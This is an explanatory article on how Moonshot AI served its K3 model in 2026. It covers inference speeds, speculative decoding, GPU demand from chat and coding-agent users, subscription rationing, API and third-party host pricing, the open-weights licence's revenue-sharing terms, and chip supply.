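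In the example of the programmer with the failing test, vLLM saves a copy of K3's tables at the end of the first request's 30,000-token prompt. K3 then writes 6,000 tokens, and Kimi Code sends back the conversation with a test result of 1,000 tokens. If vLLM has only that one copy, K3 has to process the last 7,000 of the 37,000 tokens. SGLang also saves a copy when a request finishes, so with SGLang, K3 might have to process only the 1,000 tokens of the test result.

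These copies use up part of the memory that the design saves. For a conversation that fills the million-token window, storing one copy every 32,000 tokens adds about 14 GB, half as much again as the MLA cache. As SemiAnalysis points out, Kimi Delta Attention's memory use is not constant in practice. The feature was also so new that vLLM left it off by default for K3 at launch.

### Measured speed

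The first public speed measurements date from the days around the release of the weights. None come from Moonshot's own clusters, and the tests used different amounts of input, so they show a range of possible speeds rather than the speed Kimi's users got.

| GPUs | Test | Output tokens per second, per user | Output tokens per second, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H200 | one short request | 16.8 | 1 |
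| 16 H200 | 54 short requests at once | not given | 9 |
| 8 GB300 | one request, about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | 111 | 14 |
| 16 GB300 | the same | 118 | 7 |
| 8 GB300 | 48 coding-agent sessions at once | 11 | 68 |

The H200 figures come from the Hugging Face user, the two single-request GB300 tests from vLLM, and the agent test from LMSYS. I divided the totals by the number of GPUs or sessions where necessary.

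The H200s were slow partly because they cannot calculate directly with MXFP4 weights and have to convert them first. Adding GPUs does little to speed up output for a single user. In vLLM's test, doubling them from 8 to 16 raised the speed by only 6 percent, because much of the time at each step goes into starting small operations and waiting for the GPUs to exchange results. Better software helped far more. LMSYS went from 44 to 113 tokens per second after 15 rounds of improvements, mostly by merging small operations and speeding up communication.

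Serving companies advertise throughput figures that look much higher. LMSYS reports 2,633 tokens per second per GPU for a system of 32 GPUs, the SGLang cookbook about 3,000 for one with 64, and vLLM more than 2,000 on GB300s. LMSYS's figure includes input tokens, which GPUs can process in large numbers at once. In one SGLang test with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, prefill alone reached 4,550 tokens per second per GPU on GB200s. A figure for total tokens is therefore little help in estimating how many answers a cluster can write unless the mix of input and output is known. SGLang's 64-GPU test also didn't reuse stored input, and a service for programmers could hardly run without such reuse.

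Operators have to balance speed for each user against the number of users. LMSYS raised the speed to 86 tokens per second per user by assigning more GPUs to decode, but total throughput per GPU fell. The tested GB300 layouts on vLLM's recipe page range from 16 GPUs working on a single request at a time to 40 GPUs serving 336 coding agents at once, more than eight per GPU. Moonshot could therefore serve many more users on the same GPUs by letting answers slow down, until memory ran out.

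### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding can make K3 generate text faster by adding a much smaller draft model. The draft model predicts the next few tokens, and K3 checks them all in a single step, much as it processes a prompt during prefill. K3 keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. The text is as good as if K3 had generated every token itself.

With a draft model called DSpark, vLLM's speed for a single user rose from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 GB300s. LMSYS, using its own draft model, went from 113 to 423. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. In vLLM's tests, K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per step for programming and similar tasks but only 2.6 for creative writing. The published test commands use random text for the slower vLLM figure and predictable prompts for the faster one, so the threefold gain probably overstates the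 benefit a little.

Making more guesses per step soon adds little. On programming prompts, four guesses per step produced an average of 3.36 tokens, five produced 3.62 and seven produced 3.84, according to vLLM's recipe page. Some published benchmarks assume a fixed number of tokens per step instead of measuring it. The SGLang cookbook's B300 figures, for example, assume 4.5.

Speculative decoding helps least when a service is full. With one user, the GPUs are idle for much of each step, so checking eight tokens takes barely longer than producing one. In a large batch, the extra tokens compete with other users' requests. LMSYS found that K3 rejected five of the eight positions it checked in a typical chat step, wasting the work spent on them. When the server is busy, LMSYS therefore estimates which guesses are likely to succeed and skips the others. With 256 requests at once, this raised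 throughput by 68 percent for chat and 24 percent for mathematics, compared with checking every guess.

Speculative decoding also leaves less memory for conversations. K3 must be able to undo rejected guesses, but its fixed-size tables are overwritten as it runs, so the simplest solution is to save a copy of them after each guess. LMSYS cut the memory needed for this by a factor of about 32 by saving only the inputs and recalculating the tables for the guesses that K3 accepts. In the SGLang cookbook's standard B300 setup, which can run without this improvement, turning on speculative decoding lowers the maximum number of simultaneous requests from 101 to 68.

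According to the *Research Notes*, Moonshot also trained a draft model for K3, of a type called EAGLE-3. The configuration it released has no built-in layers for guessing ahead, and both LMSYS and Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, trained their own draft models for the launch. This suggests they did not have Moonshot's, though it does not prove that Moonshot deliberately held it back. Moonshot may have been using its draft model since 16 July, in which case it already had some of this speed-up when it ran short of GPUs.

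## How subscribers fill a cluster and how Moonshot rationed it

The same GPUs can serve far more people chatting with K3 than running coding agents. The size of Moonshot's shortage therefore depended on how people used the model as well as how many subscribed.

### From users to GPU-hours

An operator can estimate how many GPUs it needs with a simple formula:

GPUs needed = active users × requests per user per hour × tokens per request ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per GPU)

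Moonshot has published none of these quantities, so this example uses two imaginary users. One asks K3 six questions in an hour, with 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output each time. The other runs a coding agent that makes 30 requests in an hour, each with 200,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output. The example assumes that a GPU generates 100 tokens per second across all its requests, somewhat more than the 68 that LMSYS measured with coding agents, and reads new input at 4,550 tokens per second, the rate in SGLang's prefill test.

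| One hour of use | Chat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 12,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Output tokens | 12,000 | 150,000 |
| GPU time for output | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |
| GPU time for input, 90 percent cached | under 1 second | 2 minutes |
| GPU time for input, nothing cached | 3 seconds | 22 minutes |

With 90 percent of the input cached, the programmer uses about 27 minutes of GPU time per hour, compared with 2 minutes for the person chatting. A thousand such programmers working at once would occupy about 450 GPUs, while a thousand people chatting would occupy about 33. The real gap is probably wider, because long inputs slow down prefill and GPUs can handle short chats in larger batches.

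These numbers include no spare capacity for peaks. Requests arrive unevenly even within a busy hour, and waiting times rise steeply as a cluster fills up. An operator that wants to keep 30 percent of its capacity free in the busiest hour needs about 650 GPUs for the thousand programmers. Those GPUs provide 15,600 GPU-hours a day, but if the programmers all work the same eight hours, they use only about 3,600. The operator can use the rest for training or for customers in other time zones.

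### Coding agents and maximum effort

A coding agent sends so many requests because it works in a loop. It reads a file, changes something, runs a test and reads the result, and it resends the whole conversation with each step. Even a simple task takes about 5 to 10 requests, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Coding Plan overview* (2026), the guide to a subscription that included Moonshot's K2.5 among other models. Moonshot AI noticed the effect in its own traffic while it was selling the K2 models, and told developers on its forum that coding was a primary use of the API, that programmers were very sensitive to speed, and that their requests were mostly input.

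People who chat stop using GPUs when they stop typing, but an agent can keep going overnight. Moonshot AI advertised K3 for this kind of work in its launch post, with examples in which K3 designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run and analysed 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 subagents working at once. At 62 tokens per second without a break, a 48-hour run would produce 10.7 million output tokens. The real number must have been lower, since an agent spends part of its time waiting for its tools, although a task that runs twenty subagents at once can use twenty times as many tokens as a task that runs one.

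K3 launched with maximum thinking effort for every question, which added to the load. If 4,000 of the agent's 5,000 output tokens per request are reasoning, halving the reasoning would cut the output to 3,000 tokens and the GPU time spent generating it from 25 minutes per hour to 15. No other change would have freed so much capacity so quickly, but Moonshot had no lighter setting ready when demand surged.

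Long reasoning also takes up memory later, because the 4,000 reasoning tokens from each request stay in the input for the rest of the session. After 64 requests, one programmer has accumulated 256,000 of these tokens, which need about 7 GB of KV cache.

### Mooncake and cache hits

Moonshot uses Mooncake, its system of separate prefill and decode machines, to limit the computation that all this input requires. In such a system, a scheduler looks for a stored cache that matches the beginning of the new request. A prefill machine loads that cache, processes only the new text and sends the result over the network to a decode machine, which writes the answer.

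Moving the cache is much faster than rebuilding it. For a conversation of 200,000 tokens, K3's cache takes up about 6 GB, which a 400-gigabit connection can carry in about an eighth of a second. Rebuilding it from the text would take a GPU at least 44 seconds at the prefill speed assumed above.

Separate machines also let an operator size each group to its share of the work. The programmer in the example needs 2 minutes of prefill for every 25 minutes of decode, so most of the GPUs should be decoding. If nothing were cached, prefill would take 22 minutes, and it would become a bottleneck that left many of the decode machines idle. The operator could move GPUs from decode to prefill, but the cluster would still have much more work to do in total.

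Moonshot reports a cache hit rate above 90 percent for coding through its official API, but it has not given a rate for subscribers or for ordinary chats, where people are more likely to start new conversations. Even among rates above 90 percent, the amount of prefill varies widely, because the GPUs have to process only the input that misses the cache. Compared with a 90 percent hit rate, a 95 percent rate halves the prefill and an 80 percent rate doubles it.

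The cache hit rate can fall when a service gets busy, as it did on the B300 server that SemiAnalysis filled with coding agents. A new subscriber on a nearly full cluster can therefore add more than one person's work, because their cache may push out someone else's. This is a good reason to stop selling subscriptions before the cluster is full.

### What a day of agent work costs at API prices

Moonshot's API prices give another measure of how much a coding agent uses. A request with 200,000 input tokens, 90 percent of them cached, and 5,000 output tokens costs about 19 cents:

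180,000 × $0.30/million + 20,000 × $3/million + 5,000 × $15/million = $0.054 + $0.060 + $0.075 = $0.189

The same request costs $0.675 with nothing cached. The next table multiplies these prices by 100 requests a day, which take the agent above a little over three hours, and by 20 working days.

| Share of input cached | One request | 100 requests | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | $0.162 | $16.20 | $324 |
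| 90 percent | $0.189 | $18.90 | $378 |
| 50 percent | $0.405 | $40.50 | $810 |
| None | $0.675 | $67.50 | $1,350 |

Kimi's most expensive subscription cost $199 a month in July 2026. At a hit rate of 90 percent, the programmer's API charges would reach $99, the price of Moonshot's Allegro plan, on the sixth working day and $199 on the eleventh.

Light use costs far less. Moonshot AI's *Membership Benefits*, the guide to its international plans, estimates that recommending a rock song costs about half a cent, so the programmer's 100 requests cost as much as nearly 3,800 song recommendations. The guide estimates that planning a week's road trip in California costs about 24 cents.

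However, API prices don't show Moonshot's costs, because they may include a profit or have been set low to win customers. They also don't follow GPU time closely. At the speeds assumed above, producing an output token takes about 45 times as much GPU time as reading a new input token, but Moonshot charges only five times as much for it. The GPU-time ratio is smaller for very long inputs, but there is no reason to expect it to match the price ratio.

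A token also costs Moonshot more when demand is high. At four in the morning, an idle GPU can produce one for little more than the price of the electricity, but in the busiest hour of a shortage, producing it also means forgoing a token that another customer would have paid for.

### Flat fees when chips are short

Subscribers don't see this difference because they pay a flat monthly fee. Within the plan's limits, another request costs them nothing extra at any hour, so they have little reason to leave an agent idle or choose a smaller model. People who expect to use Kimi heavily also have the most to gain from subscribing.

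Suppose ten people pay $99 a month. Nine of them use $30 worth of tokens each at API prices, and the tenth, the programmer, uses $378 worth. Together they pay $990 for $648 worth of use. While Moonshot has GPUs to spare, it has no reason to object to the programmer. In a shortage, though, the programmer pays $99 for capacity that Moonshot could have sold to an API customer for $378, or used to serve twelve more light users, who would have paid almost $1,200 in total.

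Moonshot had begun metering its subscriptions by resource use before K3. Under an older system, each feature had its own allowance, such as 20 agent tasks and 20 presentations, and every task counted the same however much work it took. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Membership Credit System Update* describes the replacement, a single pool of credits from which each task draws according to the resources it uses. A subscriber who made only presentations could now make 40 to 50 a month instead of 20.

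Kimi Code also switched from counting requests to counting tokens, as Moonshot explained in a reply in the forum thread *Error code*. Counting requests is a bad way to limit coding agents, because a request for a song recommendation counts the same as a 200,000-token prompt. The change confused customers at first. The user who started the thread kept getting a message about too many requests, and Moonshot suggested that the cause was a limit on simultaneous requests, which the software didn't distinguish from a used-up quota.

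Kimi Code also limits how much each member can use in any five hours, so that nobody can use up a week's allowance at once. These limits affected some people well before K3. In another thread, *On $99 plan but ran out of quota in 3 days*, Moonshot told an Allegro subscriber that the plan should be enough for any individual user and explained the five-hour limit.

Quotas like these limit what one member can cost the company, but a company usually sells more quota than it could serve if everyone used all of it. Alibaba's coding plan, for instance, allowed 90,000 requests a month for $50, or about a twentieth of a cent per request. Such a plan works as long as most members use a small part of their allowance or use it at different times. When a new model comes out, many members want to try it on the same weekend, and the company may not have enough capacity to serve them.

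### Ways to ration a cluster

A company that cannot add GPUs fast enough to meet demand has to ration the ones it has. It can raise prices, cut quotas, make users wait, shorten the model's reasoning or stop accepting new customers.

Higher prices discourage the uses that people value least, but only API customers feel them immediately. Subscribers had already paid for the month or the year, so a price rise would have done little to relieve Moonshot's clusters that weekend. It would also have weakened one of K3's main attractions. Moonshot had, however, already sold faster service to users willing to pay for it. In May 2024, two months after the outage, it introduced "priority use" of the chatbot, at prices from 5.2 yuan for four days to 399 yuan for a year, according to The Star's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi Chatbot, China’s answer to ChatGPT, offers premium service* (2024). The large API customers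 that made prepaid commitments after K2.5 bought the same advantage on a much larger scale.

Lower quotas cut usage immediately, mostly among the heaviest users. New customers can still join, but existing ones get less than they thought they had bought. Anthropic lowered quotas for Fable 5 in the same week.

A company can ration access through queues without announcing it. Answers slow down or some requests fail, and people give up or try again later. Slow answers also limit coding agents, because an agent usually has to wait for one reply before it can send the next request. But a programmer with a deadline waits as long as someone idly testing K3, unless the company prioritizes some users. Failed requests can also add to the load when software keeps resending them.

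Reducing how much the model reasoned would have made the service slightly worse for everyone. Answers to easy questions might hardly have changed, but results on difficult programming tasks could have suffered. Moonshot would also have been weakening the model just as people were forming their first opinion of it, and its published benchmark results all came from the maximum reasoning setting.

When Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions, it put nearly the whole burden on people who had not yet paid. Alibaba had done something similar in March 2026, when it closed the cheaper Lite version of its coding plan to new subscribers but let existing ones continue, renew and upgrade. A halt stops the number of subscribers from growing, but it frees no capacity, and existing subscribers can still use more than before.

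Moonshot AI's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026), published the day after the halt, confirmed that members on the 199-yuan plan could upgrade to the 699-yuan one. Each upgrade would add to the load much as a new subscriber would. Moonshot presumably accepted this because refusing more money from paying members would have been hard to reconcile with its promise to put them first.

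The halt also cost Moonshot sales when interest in K3 was highest, and some would-be subscribers may have gone to a competitor, according to Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members* (2026). The article argues that continuing to sell subscriptions would have risked slower service and tighter limits for existing members. It also notes that Moonshot had not said how many people it would admit in each batch or in what order plans would return.

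### From two memberships back to one pool

Moonshot also planned to separate programmers from other subscribers. According to its letter of 19 July, which 杨 reprinted, one membership would cover the Kimi website, app and Kimi Work, and another would cover Kimi Code, so that the company could match computing power to users more precisely. The Next Web interpreted this as a way to stop programmers from using up the computing power that everyone shared.

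With separate memberships, Moonshot could have reopened the general plan first, since each new member would have needed little GPU time, and sold coding places only as new GPUs arrived. It could have charged programmers more without raising the price for people who wanted help with a presentation. It would also have had a better idea of how much capacity it was committing with each sale.

The Kimi Code documentation already described the separation as starting on 20 July. Arkolith's *Kimi K3 Pauses New Signups as Compute Runs Hot* reported that the coding plan would have its own quota, with weekly and five-hour limits but no monthly cap. On the same day, Moonshot apologised in its notice for confusing explanations and said it was revising the new plans after users' questions and suggestions. It said it could not sell them yet because it lacked computing capacity.

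No reliable source says when Moonshot resumed selling subscriptions to new customers. Moonshot AI's *Membership Pricing and Plan Overview* includes a screenshot, dated 19 October, of a new set of plans for China, so sales may have reopened at any time in the three months before that date or shortly after it. It is also unclear whether Moonshot admitted people in batches, as it had promised, and when it introduced the lower-effort settings.

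The new plans do not follow the July proposal. Moonshot AI's *Membership Subscription Benefits* lists one shared pool of credits for Kimi Code, Kimi Work, K3 and the other features, so a programmer who uses up the month's credits has none left for presentations. Moonshot's undated help page *Kimi Code Benefits* still describes a separate pool for coding, but the page is probably left over from the earlier design. Moonshot has not explained why it gave up the separation.

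A trace of it remains in Go, the cheapest Chinese plan at 49 yuan a month, which does not include Kimi Code, although Andante, the cheapest of the older plans, did. Subscribers in China now have to pay at least 99 yuan a month to use Kimi Code. The Chinese edition of Moonshot AI's *Membership Benefits* describes the change from the older plans as new names with unchanged prices. Internationally, the cheapest current plan, Plus, includes Kimi Code.

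The higher plans offer multiples of a basic amount of agent credits:

| Chinese plan | Price per month | Agent credits | Price per multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | ¥99 | 2× | ¥49.50 |
| Pro | ¥199 | 4× | ¥49.75 |
| Max | ¥699 | 14× | ¥49.93 |
| Ultra | ¥1,399 | 28× | ¥49.96 |

Plan prices rise almost exactly in proportion to the credits included, so heavy users get no bulk discount. Unused credits expire at the end of each month. The fixed-price subscription works much like prepaid use at a rate below that of the API. Members who run out can keep working by buying what Moonshot calls Extra Usage at close to API prices, starting at $10 on the international plans, with an upper limit of $1,000 a day.

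Moonshot also reserves some of the most demanding features for higher plans. Kimi Code offers K3 on Plus and above, but the full million-token context and faster output require at least Pro. Limiting the context saves a good deal of memory. Plus and Pro members can run two agent tasks at once, and Max and Ultra members can run four.

Kimi Code's limits became looser in one respect, because new members have no weekly limit. They have a five-hour limit and a monthly pool, while people on the older plans still have all three. The July proposal had kept the weekly limit and dropped the monthly one. A weekly limit spreads a heavy user's work over the month, so Moonshot would have had more reason to keep it if its clusters had still been close to full in October.

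Even so, members ran into limits again within days of the launch of K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Early on 26 October, Moonshot apologised for throttling members and using up their credits unnecessarily, according to *Kimi致歉K3.1 Pro限流* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). The company accepted the blame and said it should have fixed the problem sooner. It gave every current subscriber back a quarter of their monthly allowance, equal to a week's use, and began cutting unnecessary calls to subagents and shortening K3.1 Pro's output.

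Moonshot did not mention a shortage of GPUs this time. Extra subagents and overlong answers can fill a cluster just as new subscribers can, so the throttling may still have been a response to heavy load. But giving every member another week's use encourages more requests, and a company as short of capacity as Moonshot was in July could hardly have handled them.

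## The release of the weights and the use of other companies' chips

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Other companies could now run K3 on their own GPUs and sell access to it. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang supported K3 the same day, so a company with suitable servers did not have to write its own serving software.

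On 22 July, before the weights were released, vLLM reported that partners approved by Moonshot and vLLM's developers were already testing deployments. According to Baseten's *How to build a day zero API for Kimi K3*, Moonshot gave the hosting company early access to the weights, and Baseten sold K3 with its full million-token context on release day. A few copies of K3 must therefore have been running on outside chips during the shortage, but customers could not use them yet. Modal, which also offered K3 on the first day, had trained its own draft model for speculative decoding, which raised the speed on agent tasks from 100 to 460 tokens per second.

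Many developers reach such hosts through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to one of the companies offering a model. Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that OpenRouter already listed seven providers on 27 July, most of them at Moonshot's price. Together AI announced a partnership with Moonshot to serve Kimi models itself. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), customers of Microsoft's cloud could also use K3 by 30 July, with the hosting company Fireworks AI supplying the capacity.

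### Prices and speeds in November

On 25 November, 19 providers offered Moonshot AI's K3 on OpenRouter. They had 28 listings in total because some sold several versions, such as a faster one at a higher price. The numbers change from week to week. Four days earlier, OpenRouter's *Kimi K3 (nitro)* showed 20 providers and 29 listings. The table groups the 25 November listings by price per million tokens of new input.

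| New input | Listings | Output | Tokens per second | Uptime | Share of K3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 to $0.45 | 9 | $9.60 to $18 | 91 to 115 | 99.9 to 100% | 59% |
| $1.20 to $2.85 | 5 | $9.50 to $18 | 22 to 76 | 98.7 to 100% | 5% |
| $3 (Moonshot's price) | 10 | $15 | 36 to 150 | 98.9 to 100% | 34% |
| $3.30 to $4.50 | 4 | $16.50 to $22.50 | 61 to 106 | 77 to 99% | 2% |

Most hosts were reliable, and the cheapest group was also fast. The nine listings in this group charged at most 15 percent of Moonshot's price for new input and handled more than half of the tokens. Their prices are closer to being proportional to the GPU time used. By the earlier estimate, output takes 45 times as much GPU time as new input. The busiest of the nine charged 35 times as much for output as for new input ($9.60 and $0.276), while Moonshot charged five times as much.

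List prices also don't reflect large differences in caching. Among the ten listings at Moonshot's price, the average price customers paid per million input tokens ranged from $0.45 to $2.22. The cheapest listing had a cache hit rate of about 95 percent, and the most expensive had a rate of 29 percent. Some of this difference may come from how customers use K3.

DeepInfra charges about 5 percent less than Moonshot for every type of token, but it adds a fee for keeping input in its cache. Storing input for five minutes adds 25 percent to the price of new input, and storing it for an hour doubles the price. A programmer who takes a break longer than the storage period may have to pay for the whole conversation again.

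Some hosts may have cut their K3 prices because customers were moving to K3.1 Pro, which is stronger in coding and financial research, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The November prices are therefore a poor guide to what capacity cost in the summer.

### Borrowing capacity through open weights

Before the weights came out, Kyle Chan, the Brookings fellow, told Scientific American that releasing them would "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". He predicted that large platforms such as Databricks would offer K3 while Moonshot kept selling its API and subscriptions. He thinks a chip shortage makes open weights more attractive to Chinese labs, though it is not the only reason they choose them.

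The argument depends on who runs the model. A reseller that forwards customers' requests to Moonshot adds to the load on Moonshot's GPUs. A true host loads the weights onto its own GPUs, which it pays for itself. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成*, an article from Tencent's technology news arm, draws this distinction and finds that a good number of K3's providers are true hosts. Chan was therefore proved right on this point within days. Together AI uses its own infrastructure in the United States. DigitalOcean chose the hardware, adapted its serving software and checked the results against Moonshot's benchmarks.

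But these hosts sell to developers through APIs. They could not sell Kimi subscriptions or serve the Kimi app, which still depended on Moonshot's own clusters. Most of the would-be subscribers Moonshot had turned away on 19 July probably wanted an app and a fixed monthly price, and the API providers offered neither.

Programmers had a better alternative, because many coding agents can connect to any API. The programmer in the earlier example, who makes 100 large requests a day, would pay Moonshot's API $378 for 20 working days. At the busiest cheap listing of November, the same work would cost about $154:

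180,000 × $0.13/million + 20,000 × $0.276/million + 5,000 × $9.60/million = $0.077 per request

That is less than the $199 Moonshot charged in July for its largest subscription. But in the last days of July, most hosts copied Moonshot's price, so the programmer would have saved little or nothing by switching.

Outside hosts could also help subscribers indirectly, because every API customer who moves to one frees GPU time that Moonshot can give to its app. Customers running coding agents free the most GPU time when they leave, and they also have the most to gain from a cheaper host. How much this helped depends on how Moonshot divided its GPUs between API customers and subscribers, which the company has never disclosed.

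Companies can also download K3 and run it for their own staff, but few have the servers, since a single copy needs at least eight B300-class GPUs. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* calls this impractical for most engineering teams because of the upfront cost and the money wasted on idle GPUs. Fireworks benefits from this claim because it sells the alternative, but the arithmetic supports it. K3 needs hundreds of simultaneous requests to make good use of its hardware, and a company with fifty programmers will rarely have that many. Analysts quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, a Reuters report from 26 August, also expect few customers to run the model themselves.

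The hosts' capacity is also limited. Fireworks charges 25 percent more for a "Priority" option on Moonshot AI's model, which it promises will be more reliable during congestion. That option would have little value if Fireworks always had spare GPUs. Open weights let Moonshot's customers use capacity elsewhere, but those customers compete for it with the users of every other model on the same machines.

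### The licence

Moonshot paid to train K3. Under an ordinary open release, other companies could have hosted the model at the same price without having spent anything on training, and kept all the revenue. Moonshot's licence is an attempt to get some of that revenue.

The licence, which Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* reproduces in full, gives broad permission to use, change, share and sell the model free of charge, but sets two conditions for large companies.

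The first covers "Model as a Service", meaning a business that gives others access to a language model and lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3. The limit applies to the group's total revenue, so a cloud company with billions in sales needs an agreement before it earns anything from K3. Resellers that only forward requests and apps that use K3 inside a particular feature do not count as Model as a Service.

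Under the second condition, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". The K2 licence already had a rule like this, as Willison points out, but it did not require hosts to make a deal.

Moonshot AI exempts internal use from both conditions, so a bank can run K3 for its employees without paying or asking permission. It also exempts anyone who gets the model through Moonshot's own products or a certified inference partner. The company behind a large app can therefore avoid showing Kimi's name by buying from a certified host, which gives hosts another reason to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

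Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that sells access to models exceeds it. The article argues that Moonshot almost certainly needed other providers to meet demand, and that the licence gives it a share of what they earn.

The licence does not set a price. According to the Reuters report, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their K3 revenue, and had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International also announced a revenue-sharing deal in July but did not give the percentage.

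If a host charged $378 a month to serve the programmer with the coding agent, a 30 percent share would give Moonshot $113. That is more than the $99 it got from its own Allegro plan, and Moonshot would not need to use any of its own GPUs. If the host charged only $154, Moonshot would get $46. Falling prices would therefore cut Moonshot's income from hosts unless usage grew enough to make up for them.

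At 30 percent, the highest rate it has asked for, Moonshot would need hosts to sell $1 billion worth of K3 a year to earn $300 million, which equals its annual recurring revenue in June. 腾讯科技 also uses the $1 billion example and doubts that Moonshot can insist on 30 percent for long. Hosts can switch to another open model when one catches up, and some competing models require no payment. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the permissive MIT licence, and Tencent's own Hy4 preview has Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive. Z.ai has a special rule for hosts of GLM-5.3, but it applies only above $10 billion in revenue and requires a security review instead of a payment.

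Hosts charged similar prices at launch, even though they pay different amounts for their GPUs and use different software. New hosts may have copied Moonshot's price until they knew their own costs. The similarity may instead be another sign of Moonshot's influence, but 腾讯科技 found no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price, and the much wider spread of prices in November fits the first explanation better.

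Moonshot had the most to gain from the three largest American clouds, but they were also the hardest to reach a deal with. Amazon's Bedrock service offered Kimi K2.5 before K3 came out, according to IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026). For K3, all three were still in early talks a month after the release. They had not agreed with Moonshot on how to split the revenue, what data it could see or how it would check the number of tokens sold, The Jerusalem Post reported. Large customers often buy a bundle of cloud services at a discount, which makes it hard to say how much of the bill is for K3. By asking for a share of the revenue, Moonshot may have delayed access to some of the largest stocks of GPUs in the world.

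The agreements also expose Moonshot to American law. The government might have trouble stopping a US company from only downloading the weights, because this may count as receiving information, a view Interconnected attributes to Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official. A company that signs a contract with Moonshot and pays it is doing business with it, which US officials can block much more easily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. If a blacklisting made such contracts illegal, American hosts would still have the weights, but most of them would have no right under the licence to sell K3.

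### Whether open models reduce the need for computing

The Decoder opened its report on the halt with the remark "So much for the idea that open source cuts computing needs." The halt is weak evidence against that idea, because Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights. If anything, it shows what happens when a popular model is still closed and its developer is short of chips.

However, the remark is right about the total amount of computing. Publishing the weights does not change the number of calculations per token, and it probably increases the number of tokens, because more companies offer the model and competition lowers the price. It can also make computing less efficient. If each of the 19 providers keeps just one copy of K3, the weights alone fill about 30 TB of GPU memory. Splitting users among hosts also makes batches smaller. If 1,024 requests are spread over sixteen hosts instead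 of sharing one copy, the GPUs must fetch about eleven times as much weight data per token.

Open weights can reduce the share of this computing that one company has to supply. Suppose a thousand programmers keep 450 of Moonshot's GPUs busy. If 600 of the programmers move to other hosts, Moonshot needs only 180 GPUs for the rest. The other hosts need at least 270, and more if their batches are small or low prices attract new users. In either case, K3 uses more GPUs in total than before, even though Moonshot no longer has a shortage.

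Openness can also save some computing, because outside engineers can improve the software. Moonshot published FlashKDA, its program for running Kimi Delta Attention during prefill, and vLLM adopted it. An independent developer, Shikhar Mishra, then made FlashKDA faster on H100s, and within a day vLLM's developers had confirmed the gains on GB300s and begun to build them into their own version. Anyone serving K3, including Moonshot, can use such improvements. They reduce the computing needed for each token, but a host may use the savings to sell more tokens.

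### Alibaba's offer and other alternatives

Customers who could not get K3 could also choose another model. When The Decoder reported the halt, Alibaba was already selling a heavily discounted preview of Qwen 3.8, which is nearly as large as K3. Alibaba runs one of China's biggest clouds and may have offered the discount because it had idle GPUs, or only because it was willing to lose money to win customers from Moonshot, which it partly owns. Nobody has published figures for how many customers switched.

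Alibaba later released the weights of Qwen 3.8 too, and like Moonshot it is seeking a share of the revenue from major users. Its new licence goes further than Moonshot's, requiring separate agreements from large providers of coding and office assistants as well as from hosts, 腾讯科技 reports. Throughout the shortage, developers could also use the older Kimi models or GLM-5.2 from other hosts, and ChatGPT and Claude subscribers could keep their subscriptions.

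### The load on Moonshot after 27 July

Moonshot has not published any measure of its load before or after the release, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the outside hosts reduced it. Revenue figures don't help either, because LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, an early September report on the company's confidential filing for a Hong Kong listing, still gave the June figure of $300 million as the latest. The date when subscriptions reopened is also unknown. It would be a useful clue, though not a conclusive one, because either new GPUs or the departure of API customers could have made the reopening possible.

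OpenRouter's figures cover only part of K3's traffic. On 25 November, no single listing at Moonshot's price handled more than 11.4 percent of the K3 tokens on the marketplace. Unless Moonshot had several listings or charged less than its official price, other companies were handling almost nine-tenths of this traffic. Some of them may have been resellers that sent requests back to Moonshot, but the fastest and cheapest listings probably came from companies running the model themselves.

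However, developers on OpenRouter are unusually willing to switch providers, since the marketplace is meant for that. OpenRouter's figures also exclude Kimi's subscribers and customers who buy directly from Moonshot, so outside hosts could have taken nearly all of the K3 business on OpenRouter while Moonshot's own clusters stayed as full as they had been in July.

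## Where Moonshot got its chips, July to November 2026

When Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions on 19 July, it promised to expand capacity at full speed but did not explain where it would get the GPUs. No public source gives the size of its cluster. A prospectus would normally show what the company spends on computing, but Moonshot made its first filing for a Hong Kong listing confidentially. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the company plans to list early in 2027.

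The available information comes from US officials, unnamed sources and a set of loan documents that Moonshot disputes. It mostly concerns Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to Chinese ones without a licence.

### What Chinese companies could buy and rent in July 2026

Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a "presumption of denial" for advanced chips like Nvidia's H200, meaning it would normally refuse a licence to ship them to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below two limits.

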